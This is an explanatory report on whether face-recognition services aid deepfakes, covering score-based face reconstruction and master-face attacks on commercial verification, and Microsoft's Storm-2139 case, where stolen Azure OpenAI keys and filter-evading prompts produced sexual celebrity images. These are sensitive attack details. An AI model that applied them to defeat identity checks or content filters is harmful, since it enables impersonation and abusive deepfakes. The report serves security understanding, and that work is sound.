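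A model's operator may also be the one who misuses it. Ghorbel and colleagues imagine an authority that buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor for its security cameras, then uses the outputs to track members of a minority. The authority could secretly run a face recogniser on the footage, but an inspector might find the extra model. With SnatchML, the inspector would find only the approved model, processing unaltered video. The authority can also use the model's internal features, which usually identify people better than the output scores do.

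This is a problem for rules that classify a system by the task its model was trained for, a criticism Ghorbel and colleagues make of the European Union's AI Act. Song and Shmatikov had earlier made a similar point about data-protection law, arguing that nobody can list everything a model has learned and that regulators should focus on how people use it. Developers can reduce the leak, for example by shrinking the model or training it to discard identity. *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 2024) reports a system that recognises expressions with 78.84% accuracy and an identity leakage ratio of 2.01%. But an inspector would still need to see what the operator does with the model's outputs.

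## What can a face-recognition service contribute to a deepfake?

A face-recognition service can sort a deepfake maker's photographs and measure how closely a fake resembles its target, but it cannot draw the fake. That takes a generator, a separate model that the maker runs or rents. Many generators rely on a face recogniser to specify whose face to draw, but in the best-known published systems, anyone can download that recogniser for free.

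### What the service does and what callers receive

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes four steps in its face-matching service, Rekognition. The software finds the face in a picture, crops and straightens it, turns it into a face embedding, and compares that embedding with another one. A face embedding is a list of numbers that a recogniser computes so that pictures of the same person lie close together. ArcFace, a widely used free recogniser, produces 512 numbers per face. Engineers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity:

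cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the embeddings u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Providers package these steps into several functions. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* describes these four, among others:

| Function | Question it answers | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Where are the faces in this picture? | A box around each face, an identifier for it, and optional details such as head pose |
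| Verification | Do these two faces belong to the same person? | A match score |
| Identification | Which person in this gallery is it? | The likeliest candidates |
| Grouping | Which of these faces belong together? | Groups of face identifiers |

A gallery is a set of faces that the customer has enrolled. In Microsoft's service, one gallery can hold up to a million people, with up to 248 pictures of each.

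A face-recognition service returns much less to callers than it computes. AWS's *CompareFaces* lists every field in the response to a comparison. For each face in the second picture, the caller gets a box, the positions of features such as the eyes, the angle of the head, and measures of brightness and sharpness. If the face matches, the caller also gets a similarity score from 0 to 100. The response includes no picture and no embedding, and AWS says that face vectors, its name for embeddings, are "never included in the output". Microsoft returns a score between 0 and 1, and warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. *Darker than Black-Box* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2021) reports that end users generally see only similarity scores.

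### Why a recogniser cannot draw

A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture contains 786,432 values. A face-recognition service returns a match score, which is one value, and other figures that describe faces in pictures the caller already has. Giving the score a new meaning through a label mapping cannot supply the rest of the values needed for a picture.

An attacker could pass the score to an image generator, but the generator would do all the drawing, and a score of 87 contains no information about features such as the shape of the nose. Adding an adversarial program to the input might make the recogniser perform a different task, such as detecting whether a face is looking left, but its output would still be a score. An attacker can combine the scores from thousands of queries to search for a face, as Razzhigaev and colleagues did, but they need their own program to draw each candidate.

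An embedding carries far more information than a score. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed ArcFace embeddings needed at least 300 to 400 components to keep a face accurate. Even a full embedding leaves out much of what a picture needs, because engineers train recognisers to ignore pose, expression, lighting and background. A generator has to get these from another picture or make them up.

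### Finding and sorting pictures of the target

The earliest deepfake software needed a collection of pictures of each person, and did not need a recogniser to swap the faces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey and benchmark, explain how it worked. One network, the encoder E, learned to compress pictures of both people. Two others, the decoders, learned to rebuild them, one for each person. To put Ana's face on Ben's body, the user compressed a picture of Ben and rebuilt it with Ana's decoder:

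swapped picture = D_Ana(E(picture of Ben))

The compressed version kept Ben's pose and expression, and the decoder could only draw Ana. The user had to retrain the software for every new pair of people.

Face recognition can speed up collecting the training pictures. Someone with hours of video could use a grouping function to sort the faces by person, or compare every face with one known photograph of the target. AWS lists finding family members in holiday videos as one use of its service, and the same steps would find a deepfake target.

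A remote service has no clear advantage over free recognisers for sorting pictures, because they compute the same kind of embedding and an occasional error does little harm. The service cannot find new pictures on the web either, because AWS customers have to build the face collections it searches. Sorting also matters less than it did, since many newer generators work from a single photograph.

### Telling the generator whose face to draw

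Those newer generators use a recogniser to avoid training on each person separately. *NullSwap* (2025) describes *SimSwap* (2021) as a milestone in this approach. SimSwap starts with two pictures, a source that supplies the identity and a target that supplies everything else. ArcFace turns the source face into an embedding, v. An encoder turns the target picture into features, which are grids of numbers that record what appears where. SimSwap then adjusts every value in each grid:

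new value = σ_v × (old value − μ) / σ + μ_v

Here μ and σ are the grid's average and spread, and SimSwap calculates their replacements, μ_v and σ_v, from the embedding. Suppose a grid contains only the values 2 and 6, so its average is 4 and spread is 2. If the embedding gives a new average of 10 and a spread of 3, the values become 7 and 13. The second is still higher than the first, so the grid keeps the target picture's layout, but its overall level and contrast now depend on the source person. After several rounds of this, a decoder draws the finished picture.

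*ID-Eraser* (2026) describes extracting an identity and injecting it into a generator as the dominant design for modern face swapping. The survey by Li and colleagues gives examples that use several kinds of generator, including the diffusion models behind many current image tools.

Arc2Face draws a person from the embedding alone, without a target picture. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a free model that turns text into pictures. They always give it the same text, "photo of a person", with the embedding inserted as if it were an extra word. They trained it on about 21 million pictures of a million people from a public face-recognition collection, after enlarging the pictures. An earlier version trained on only 70,000 pictures, each of a different person, produced much weaker likenesses.

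The researchers tested the finished model on 500 computer-generated faces that were not in its training data. Its pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to the faces they were meant to copy and 0.37 to the closest training faces, so the model was not simply reproducing faces it was trained on. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) puts the loosest threshold that many recognisers use for a match at about 0.34. The 0.74 may overstate the likeness, because ArcFace both supplied the embeddings and scored the results. But the Arc2Face researchers report a similar pattern with a different recogniser, and 50 human judges strongly preferred Arc2Face's likenesses to those of its closest rival. An add-on also lets the user choose the pose and expression. *Arc2Avatar* (2025) extends the method to three-dimensional heads, again from a single photograph.

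AWS withholds its embeddings, and even a commercial endpoint that returns them is a poor source for such a generator. Each recogniser maps faces to embeddings in its own way, so a generator trained on ArcFace embeddings cannot use those from a different recogniser. A deepfake maker would have to train a new generator on the company's embeddings. For a training set as large as Arc2Face's, that would take 21 million queries, which would cost about $25,000 at the $1.20 per thousand that Clarifai charged in the reprogramming experiments, whereas ArcFace produces embeddings for free.

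Microsoft states in its documentation for the Azure Face service that "the original images cannot be reconstructed" from a facial template, its term for an embedding. That can be true of the original photograph, because the embedding largely leaves out its background and lighting. But someone might still generate a new, recognisable picture of the same person, as Arc2Face does from another recogniser's embeddings. An intruder who obtained Microsoft's templates could not use them with Arc2Face, but might train a decoder for them. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe an earlier system, NBNet, that learned to turn a recogniser's embeddings into faces without access to the recogniser's weights.

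### Training for likeness

A recogniser can also act as a judge while engineers train a generator. SimSwap computes an embedding of each swapped face and compares it with the embedding of the source:

identity loss = 1 − cos(v_result, v_source)

If the similarity is 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and training changes the generator's weights to reduce it. Additional losses preserve the target's expression and other details, since otherwise the generator could copy the source picture.

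Training a face-swap generator with a recogniser works best when the recogniser runs locally, because the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the recogniser to the pixels of the swapped face, and from there into the generator. A service that returns only scores doesn't provide this gradient, so the engineers would have to estimate it by zeroth-order optimisation, separately for each training picture. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 values, more than the border that Tsai and colleagues struggled to train through paid services.

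Some designs need more access. *FaceDancer* (2023) compares features from inside ArcFace to help preserve expression, head pose and lighting. The AWS response does not include such internal features. BlendFace, another swapper in the survey by Li and colleagues, retrains the recogniser so that its embeddings concentrate on identity. A customer cannot retrain a provider's model through an ordinary matching endpoint.

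A generator can be trained to reproduce a person's likeness without a recogniser scoring its output. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues trained Arc2Face to remove noise from photographs, given the embedding of the person shown, with no separate identity loss. Most deepfake makers don't need to train a generator anyway, because researchers publish finished ones.

### Checking the result

Researchers already use free recognisers to check whether a picture still looks like the right person. Li and colleagues tested downloadable pretrained versions of 14 open-source face swappers this way. For each swapped face, a recogniser searched the source pictures for the closest match. The table shows how often it found the right person in the basic test, which used 4,500 pairs of videos. Pose error measures how far the head moved from its position in the target picture, and FID measures how much the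 results differ statistically from real pictures. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Face swapper | Right person found (%) | Pose error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 96.9 | 2.84 | 30.5 |
| Face-Adapter | 95.5 | 4.38 | 23.8 |
| SimSwap | 90.0 | 2.14 | 21.8 |
| FaceDancer | 72.8 | 3.42 | 19.1 |
| FSGAN | 65.1 | 3.34 | 56.2 |
| DiffSwap | 15.6 | 3.67 | 96.6 |

Several free tools produce likenesses that a recogniser accepts, but using identity features does not guarantee success. DiffSwap uses them and did very badly. A good match does not guarantee a convincing picture either. FaceDancer's results were closer to real pictures than InsightFace's by the FID measure, although the recogniser matched them to the right person much less often. Someone making a deepfake to fool people therefore has to check the picture as well as the recogniser's score.

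The same kind of check is useful with general image editors, which change photographs from written instructions. They don't require an embedding, but they may alter the person's face. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.39 between original faces and versions edited by a GPT model, which tended to make faces more symmetrical or "professional". *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) used ArcFace to compare faces before and after editing in an existing collection of edited pictures, and found a similarity of 0.30. Editors differ considerably. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), Google's Nano-Banana and Flux.1 Kontext-Pro preserved identity best among the models tested, and most models did worst when asked to change the person's pose. A deepfake maker can generate several versions and use ArcFace to pick the closest match to the original face.

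### What an attacker cannot download

For most deepfakes, breaking into a face-recognition service would be wasted effort. Free models can do every face-recognition task involved in making a deepfake, and they are better suited to supplying embeddings and guiding training than an endpoint that returns only scores. Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) swapped faces in real time on a phone.

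A private gallery is different because an attacker cannot download the list of people that a company or government has enrolled. Access to its search function could help the attacker identify a stranger in a photograph and so choose a victim. But it would supply few pictures for a deepfake. Amazon Rekognition stores feature vectors, not the faces themselves (AWS, *index-faces*), and a search returns the matching entries in order of similarity (AWS, *SearchFacesByImage*). Microsoft labels its templates with random identifiers, so an intruder would also need the customer's records to match them to names.

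Film and television archives are an exception. Microsoft allows approved customers to search them for a particular face, and an intruder with access to both the search function and the footage might quickly collect hours of video of one person. The footage would be more valuable than the search function, since the intruder could search it with a free recogniser.

An attacker also cannot download the exact system that a victim's bank uses, which is the strongest reason to want access to a particular endpoint. Customers sometimes open accounts by sending a selfie and a photo ID, and a fake that passes ArcFace may not pass the bank's recogniser. Kim and colleagues found that faces they designed using only their own recogniser did not reliably fool others, and that scores from the target service helped.

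An attacker may not need access to the bank's own endpoint. If the bank uses a commercial service that sells to anyone, the attacker can open an account there and query the same model. Stolen access is more useful when the provider vets its customers, as Microsoft does. Either way, the attacker still has to guess the bank's match threshold, because AWS, for example, lets the customer choose it. AWS gives 95 as an example for checking identities and 80 for sorting photographs and videos. The bank may also use liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and a high match score does not show whether a fake would pass that test.

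## Can match scores alone yield a face that the service accepts?

An attacker can use match scores to find a face that the service accepts, provided the scores measure how closely the attacker's pictures match the target's face. A hundred scores can be enough. The resulting picture often looks nothing like the target, so it may fool the service without fooling a person.

### Hill climbing

An ordinary password check gives the same answer to every wrong guess, so a guesser learns almost nothing from each one. A match score, however, measures how close the guess came, as Adler (2003) pointed out in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but if a login page showed how many letters were in the right place, someone could find the password in about 200 guesses by changing one letter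 at a time and keeping the improvements.

Hill climbing applies the same idea to faces. A program makes small changes to a picture and keeps those that raise the score. Adler's program had no information except which record it was attacking and the scores it received. In one example, it started with a photograph of someone who looked quite unlike the target. The score rose from 0.72, which indicated very different people, to 0.94, which indicated a very probable match. The eyebrows, nose and mouth changed most. The hair, ears and width of the face hardly changed, probably because the recogniser did not record them, so its scores contained no information about them.

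Vendors claimed at the time that nobody could recreate a face from a stored template. Adler's attack did not require seeing the template, so encrypting the template would not have stopped it. In *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, Adler (2004) found that rounding the scores slows hill climbing but does not prevent it.

*On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (Galbally, McCool and colleagues, 2009) tested such attacks on two face-verification systems, one that compared whole faces and one that compared parts of them. The attacks succeeded against more than 85% of the accounts they targeted.

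### Reconstructing faces from a modern recogniser

Razzhigaev and colleagues attacked ArcFace, searching only blends of 1,024 face-like patterns to avoid wasting queries on pictures that looked nothing like faces. After 50,000 queries per target, the reconstructed faces had an average similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 to the originals, as measured by ArcFace.

FaceNet, a recogniser not used in the search, gave a similarity of only 0.62 to 0.63, so much of the apparent likeness came from peculiarities of ArcFace. But the reconstructions still preserved much of each person's identity. In a standard test of telling matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, FaceNet was 94.59% accurate with the reconstructions and 97.67% accurate with real photographs.

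Razzhigaev and colleagues advanced on earlier work by recovering recognisable faces from a deep network's similarity scores alone, with a sixth of the queries that the best earlier method had used. Adler had done much the same with older software, although Razzhigaev and colleagues believed they were the first to recover such faces from scores alone. They did not test a commercial service. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) also reconstructs colour faces from similarity scores alone.

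### Why one test found 5% and another 93%

The first results on Amazon's and Microsoft's services were poor. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who has stolen a face embedding and wants to know whose it is. They computed embeddings with their own recogniser and used four methods to turn them back into faces. They then searched for each reconstructed face in a gallery of 5,000 people that they had enrolled with Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure. Each search could return up to five candidates.

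The best method, which used code from Razzhigaev and colleagues, put the right person among the candidates less than 5% of the time on either service. The other three did so 1% of the time or less. Five names drawn at random would include the right one 0.1% of the time, so the reconstructions carried some information, but an attacker could not have relied on them. For some methods, up to 85% of searches returned only wrong people. Many faces reconstructed by the same method matched the same wrong person, apparently because each method leaves similar traces in every image it produces.

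People did better when they chose from a short list. In a survey of 200 participants, each question showed a reconstructed face and five candidates picked by a local recogniser. Participants identified about half the matches on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, attacked Amazon's CompareFaces with only 100 queries per target. They chose all the pictures in advance, whereas a hill-climbing attack uses each score to choose the next picture. More than 20% of their reconstructed faces passed as the target on CompareFaces, and more than 96% did on CosFace, an open-source recogniser.

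*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, raised the success rate on CompareFaces to as much as 93.87% at the default threshold of 80 out of 100, again with 100 pictures fixed in advance. That count excludes some preparatory queries, which do not involve the target and which the attacker makes only once. The success rate was as low as 67%, depending on the photographs, the generator and the kind of face required. Each face also had to show a trait that the target lacked, which made the test more demanding, since a picture meant to pass as a particular woman might have to look like a man.

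At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the success rate in the main test was at most 13.7%. That is not an upper limit for other tests, since between 9% and 41% of the faces passed at the same threshold in a separate test on celebrity photographs.

The figures of under 5% and over 93% come from different tests, so the rise does not measure three years of progress. Wenger and colleagues needed the service to pick one person out of 5,000. In the 2025 test, it only had to give one pair of faces a score of 80 or more. A picture can easily pass that test and still resemble several other people in a gallery more closely than it resembles the target.

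The attackers also had different information. Wenger and colleagues worked from another recogniser's embeddings and hoped that the likeness would carry over to Amazon's and Microsoft's services. The 2025 researchers used Amazon's own service to score how closely each of their pictures matched the target. When they skipped those queries and relied on their own recogniser, their success rate fell to between 24% and 48% on one collection of photographs and to almost zero on another.

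### Why 100 pictures can be enough

The explanation is geometric. Most modern recognisers give every face embedding a length of 1, so two faces match if the angle between their embeddings is small enough. The loosest common threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.34, allows an angle of up to about 70 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

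Suppose the embedding has d numbers, and the attacker can only produce faces whose embeddings lie in a subspace with a smaller number of dimensions, k, much as a flat sheet is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. The attacker's best choice is the direction in the subspace closest to the target, which is the direction of the target's projection, or shadow, onto the subspace.

Let the target be a random direction u, and choose the axes so that the subspace consists of the first k of them. Because u has length 1,

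u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

No axis is special, so each square has an average of 1/d. The cosine of the angle between u and its projection is the length of the projection, so

average of cos² = average of (u₁² + … + u_k²) = k/d

With d = 512 and k = 128, the average squared cosine is 0.25. The typical cosine is therefore 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, which is inside the 70-degree threshold. Almost every random target falls inside it too, because the squared cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a target would have to be nearly five standard deviations below average to fall outside.

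Kim and colleagues combine this with a conjecture that faces sharing a trait, such as being male, fill a subspace of this kind. If they do, then for almost any woman there is a male face that the recogniser will accept as her. To test the conjecture on men, women, Black people and white people, they found the main directions in which each group's embeddings vary, blended those directions, and used Arc2Face to generate faces from the blends. The faces still showed the group's shared trait. This is reasonable support for the conjecture in those four groups, but not proof.

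The same geometry explains why the attacker can choose the pictures in advance. Each score places the target relative to one known face, much as a distance from a landmark helps fix a position on a map. With a hundred scores, the attacker can locate the target's projection onto the subspace that the hundred faces define. The attacker's own generator then generates a face from that point.

### Stricter thresholds

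The formula suggests that a stricter threshold should defeat the attack. With 100 pictures and a 512-number embedding, the typical angle is about 64 degrees. For the open-source recognisers tested in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), a threshold that lets through only one impostor in a million requires an angle below about 56 to 59 degrees. The 2024 attack failed at this level, with about 0.2% of its faces passing on one of these recognisers.

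The embeddings of real faces, however, vary much more in some directions than in others, so an attacker can choose pictures that cover the directions that matter most. With a perfect generator and full knowledge of the recogniser, choosing pictures this way raised the average cosine to 0.64, an angle of 50 degrees. The researchers also built a more accurate generator and corrected better for the differences between their own recogniser and the target's.

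They then ran the new attack and the 2024 attack on the same version of CompareFaces, with 100 scores per target. The table shows the percentage of faces that passed for each of three standard photograph collections. The last column shows the new attack with Arc2Face, which produces sharper pictures than the researchers' own generator.

| Photographs | 2024 attack, threshold 80 | 2024 attack, threshold 99 | New attack, threshold 80 | New attack, threshold 99 | With Arc2Face, threshold 99 |
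|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 21.1 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 92.8 | 53.9 |
| CFP-FP | 14.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| AgeDB | 15.5 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 44.8 |

At thresholds of 80 and 90 on Amazon's service, about 60 scores were enough for nearly every face on LFW to pass. Success on the open-source recognisers was lower, ranging from 33% to 89% at the one-in-a-million threshold. The recogniser that differed most from the attackers' own was the hardest to fool. It is not known how often an impostor would pass at a score of 99 on Amazon's service, so these figures do not show that it is weaker than the open-source models.

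The successful faces are only 128 by 128 pixels and visibly differ from their targets, but some scored higher than a second real photograph of the same person. The researchers sent every picture directly to the service as a file. They did not test whether a printed or displayed version would get past a camera and a liveness check.

### Who can obtain the scores?

These tests give the attacker access that is hard to get in practice. The researchers supplied both faces to CompareFaces, but an attacker who has a photograph of the victim could submit it instead of reconstructing the face. The attack is useful when the face on file is hidden and the attacker can still see scores against it, but a customer who logs in to a bank with a selfie normally learns only whether the login worked.

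In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, a paper from the same university laboratory, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that attacks of this kind often assume an insider, such as a developer who can read the raw scores, and that international standards generally treat such access as unrealistic. The 93% to 97% success rates at threshold 99 therefore show what someone could do with leaked scores, but give little evidence of how often an outsider could get those scores.

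Someone who wants to disguise their own face does not have this problem. In the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues made artificial profile pictures from their own selfies and uploaded them to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, which award a badge to users whose live face matches their profile pictures. The researchers' real faces passed the live check, and the apps verified profiles that showed someone else, sometimes of a different gender.

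This is a more practical use of match scores, because the attacker doesn't need anyone else's records. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Amazon Rekognition, and anyone can open an account with Rekognition and query it about their own face. Kim and colleagues warn that romance scammers could use the attack. But they give no success rate for the apps, and they describe the attack as only partially effective on Tinder, whose supplier they could not confirm.

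### Faces that match many people

Paik and colleagues consider an attacker with much less access, who knows nothing about the person on file, gets between 5 and 30 attempts, and learns only whether each one succeeded. This attacker has a better chance of a false match with faces that resemble as many people as possible than with photographs of random people, just as a password thief does better by trying the most common passwords first.

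Researchers call these master faces. Early versions attracted attention, but follow-up studies found that they worked on outdated recognisers and did no better than random faces on modern ones. Master faces made for one recogniser also rarely worked on another. Paik and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can buy access to the same commercial service that the target company uses. The attacker uses the service's match scores to learn how it arranges faces, then looks for the places where they are most crowded. No query involves the victim or the target company.

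For Amazon's service, this was a one-time cost of about $100, after which the attacker could prepare any number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of people in the LFW collection who matched at least one of the attacker's faces. The false match rate is the share of random pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts.

| Attempts | False match rate | Random faces | Master faces |
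|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.493 | 1.365 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.920 | 5.218 |
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.294 | 0.817 |

Across all the tests on Amazon's service, master faces were 1.75 to 6.57 times as successful as random ones. On open-source recognisers, they were up to 9.5 times as successful. The ratios at the strictest setting are based on very few matches. The 1.75 ratio, for example, comes from a success rate of 0.014% on a collection of 10,572 people, or one or two people.

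An attacker with five attempts at one bank account would still almost certainly fail. The danger is greater when a match with anyone on file is enough, as with a door that opens for any employee. If the chance of matching one person is ρ, the chance of matching at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

If matches are independent, then with 1,000 employees and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five random faces would open the door about 39% of the time, and five master faces about 76% of the time. The operator would need a far stricter threshold even if master faces did not exist.

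The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they also matched women and people of other ethnic groups. Paik and colleagues attribute this appearance to the public photo collection they used to make the faces, since such collections contain more white people and men. The researchers did not try any of the faces on a working login system.

### Do face services recognise ordinary deepfakes?

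A face can also pass without the use of match scores. Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021), in *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, sent about 16,200 deepfake images to the celebrity-recognition services of Amazon, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The images were made without using the services. Some came from existing collections or websites, and the researchers made others with published tools and a phone app.

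The results depended heavily on the type of deepfake. The most successful set contained pictures of celebrities animated with another person's movements. Microsoft's service gave the celebrity's name for 78.0% of these images and Amazon's for 68.7%. An animated picture starts with the celebrity's real face, so it is unsurprising that a recogniser could still identify it. For one large collection of face swaps, and for pictures that blended two celebrities, both services named the intended person less than 22% of the time.

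Tariq and colleagues also counted how often a service named any celebrity, which happened up to 99.9% of the time. This is a weak measure of impersonation because it includes wrong names. Naver's service, for example, seldom gave the intended name but often gave another celebrity's.

These results count as successful attacks only if the service should have rejected the fakes. A celebrity recogniser reports whom a face resembles, and a good deepfake of an actor does resemble the actor. A deepfake maker may therefore need only an ordinary fake to get a match. This becomes a security problem when another company treats a match as proof that a picture is real.

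### Is this reprogramming?

Reconstructing a face from match scores involves specially made inputs, which Microsoft's face-recognition example lacks. This reconstruction is still not reprogramming in the 2018 sense, because the service continues its original task of comparing two faces and returning their similarity. The attacker interprets the score as a measure of similarity, without a label mapping that gives it a new meaning, and uses their own generator to draw the face.

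The attacks with 100 fixed pictures come closer to adversarial reprogramming. The attacker prepares the pictures once and uses them against every target, as with an adversarial program, and a fixed calculation turns the outputs into something the provider never meant to disclose. Unlike an adversarial program, however, the pictures do not change how the network processes the attacker's input. In a few examples, Kim and colleagues used targets that were not faces and still produced faces that matched them. The service was still comparing pictures in these cases, although outside its intended domain.

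Model hijacking is a better name, and the closest relative is SnatchML, which identified people from an emotion model's scores.

A deepfake generator guided by a face service's scores would fit the literal wording Microsoft used in 2019. Hill climbing shows that such a generator is possible, and the reconstructions by Razzhigaev and colleagues were recognisable. The newer attacks need far fewer queries, but an image that the recogniser matches to the target is of little use as a deepfake if people don't see the likeness.

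## Has poor access control on AI services led to deepfakes?

Yes, although the best-documented case involved an image generator, not a face recogniser. Microsoft says that in 2024 a group it calls Storm-2139 used customers' stolen credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service and sold that access. The buyers made thousands of abusive pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. Other recent complaints are about what a company's own tool would generate, and better protection against theft would not have prevented those images.

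### How Storm-2139 got in

Azure OpenAI Service lets Microsoft's business customers use OpenAI's models. In 2024 these included DALL·E, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The customer's software usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and digits that nobody could guess. But anyone who copies a key can send requests as the customer. Keys often leak when programmers leave them in code they later publish.

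In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team found someone using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, Microsoft said in May 2025.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members of the network behind the keys into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the pictures. The software gave users a simple form to fill in, so they did not have to write any code. This is close to the façade around an API that Microsoft's engineers had warned about in 2019, except that the underlying service generated images.

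Companies other than Microsoft were also targeted. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two others ran software that worked with several companies' AI services.

### Whose access control failed?

Microsoft's accounts of how the group got the keys differ slightly. The February 2025 post says that members scraped them from public sources, and the May account says that customers had left them exposed on a public platform. The complaint alleges "systematic API Key theft" from multiple customers, but says that Microsoft does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data, so some keys may have come from break-ins rather than careless publication.

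Customer carelessness is only part of the explanation, since most Azure services use key-based login by default. A key alone does little to establish who is using it, and Microsoft advises customers to use a stronger method for live products.

The stolen keys also let these users bypass checks that would have stopped most of them from opening an account. Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service, so Microsoft decided which customers were eligible. Customers had to give accurate contact details and accept a code of conduct that banned sexually explicit content. But Microsoft had vetted the companies that owned the keys, so a stranger with a stolen key could use the service without going through these checks.

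Monitoring has a similar weakness. According to the complaint, Microsoft's software flags customers who repeatedly request or receive harmful content, and authorised employees may then review the flagged content. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. When a thief is using the customer's key, that email goes to the victim. It may alert them, but the thief can keep using the key until someone cancels it, and can then switch to another.

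Users with access also had to get past safeguards to produce the images. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL·E's training data and tried to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces. Microsoft added filters that checked the request and the result. Users entered thousands of prompts designed to evade these measures, and some succeeded. Microsoft says it has since dealt with the methods they used.

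A paying customer who found the same gaps could have made the same pictures, at least until Microsoft closed the account. Stolen keys made this safer for the people using them, because the activity was attributed and billed to someone else. The deepfakes therefore resulted from failures to control both who could use the generator and what it could produce.

Some users may only have wanted the computing power. According to the complaint, three of the seven unnamed users gained unlawful access but did not appear to make anything that broke the content rules. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had worried that attackers would steal computing time by reprogramming a model. In this case, people stole it using what was in effect a copied password, then used the model for the kind of work it was built to do.

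Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much they took. The complaint says only that the services were worth more than $5,000, the minimum loss required under the hacking law. Microsoft also published an anonymous tip to its lawyers that described one relay service with over 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts could run to millions. The tip is weak evidence because several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame one another.

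### The lawsuit and what came of it

The main events, as Microsoft and the court papers report them, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the stolen keys |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia |
| 10 January 2025 | The court filings become public, including an order that lets Microsoft seize a website the group relied on |
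| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft files an amended complaint that names four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam |
| March 2025 | Microsoft refers the matter to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol |

According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme...*, the suit relies on laws against hacking, copyright circumvention, trademark misuse and racketeering. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used other people's keys to get past a technical barrier, which makes the hacking claim more straightforward than it would be against someone who reprogrammed a model through their own account.

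The amended complaint lists six people who supplied the tools and seven who used them. Microsoft's May 2025 account also lists six suppliers but ten users, and Microsoft didn't explain the difference. It dropped its claims against one supplier, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complicating any criminal case, but left open the possibility of suing that person again.

Investigators traced many of the pictures through Content Credentials, a label that Microsoft's service attaches to the images it generates. The group's software could remove the label, but copies saved on the group's own server still carried it.

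Microsoft describes the lawsuit as a powerful deterrent, citing how the group's members reacted to the seizure: they panicked, turned on each other and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. This shows the suit disrupted the group, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much key theft or image abuse continued afterwards, by its members or others.

The last dated step in the case that Microsoft has described in any detail is the March 2025 referrals, reported in its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cybercrime cases with entries up to June 2026, includes the group under the name FizzDogg. According to the entry, Microsoft seized the domains used to sell access and cut off the group's revenue. The entry includes no arrest, conviction or final judgment, although the list does include arrests in Nigeria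 and prison sentences in Egypt for two unrelated cases. Almost everything known about Storm-2139 comes from Microsoft, which is suing it, and the public accounts do not include a defence from the people Microsoft named.

### Cases without stolen keys

In November 2026, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualised deepfakes that they say xAI's chatbot Grok generated, some of them of children. Their claims do not involve theft. International Business Times' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the states allege the company failed to provide adequate safeguards, and that these are the first state lawsuits of their kind against Musk's AI.

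If the states are right, the weakness was in what Grok would produce. A stricter login would keep out some users and make others easier to trace, but it would not stop the model from drawing such images for anyone who logged in.

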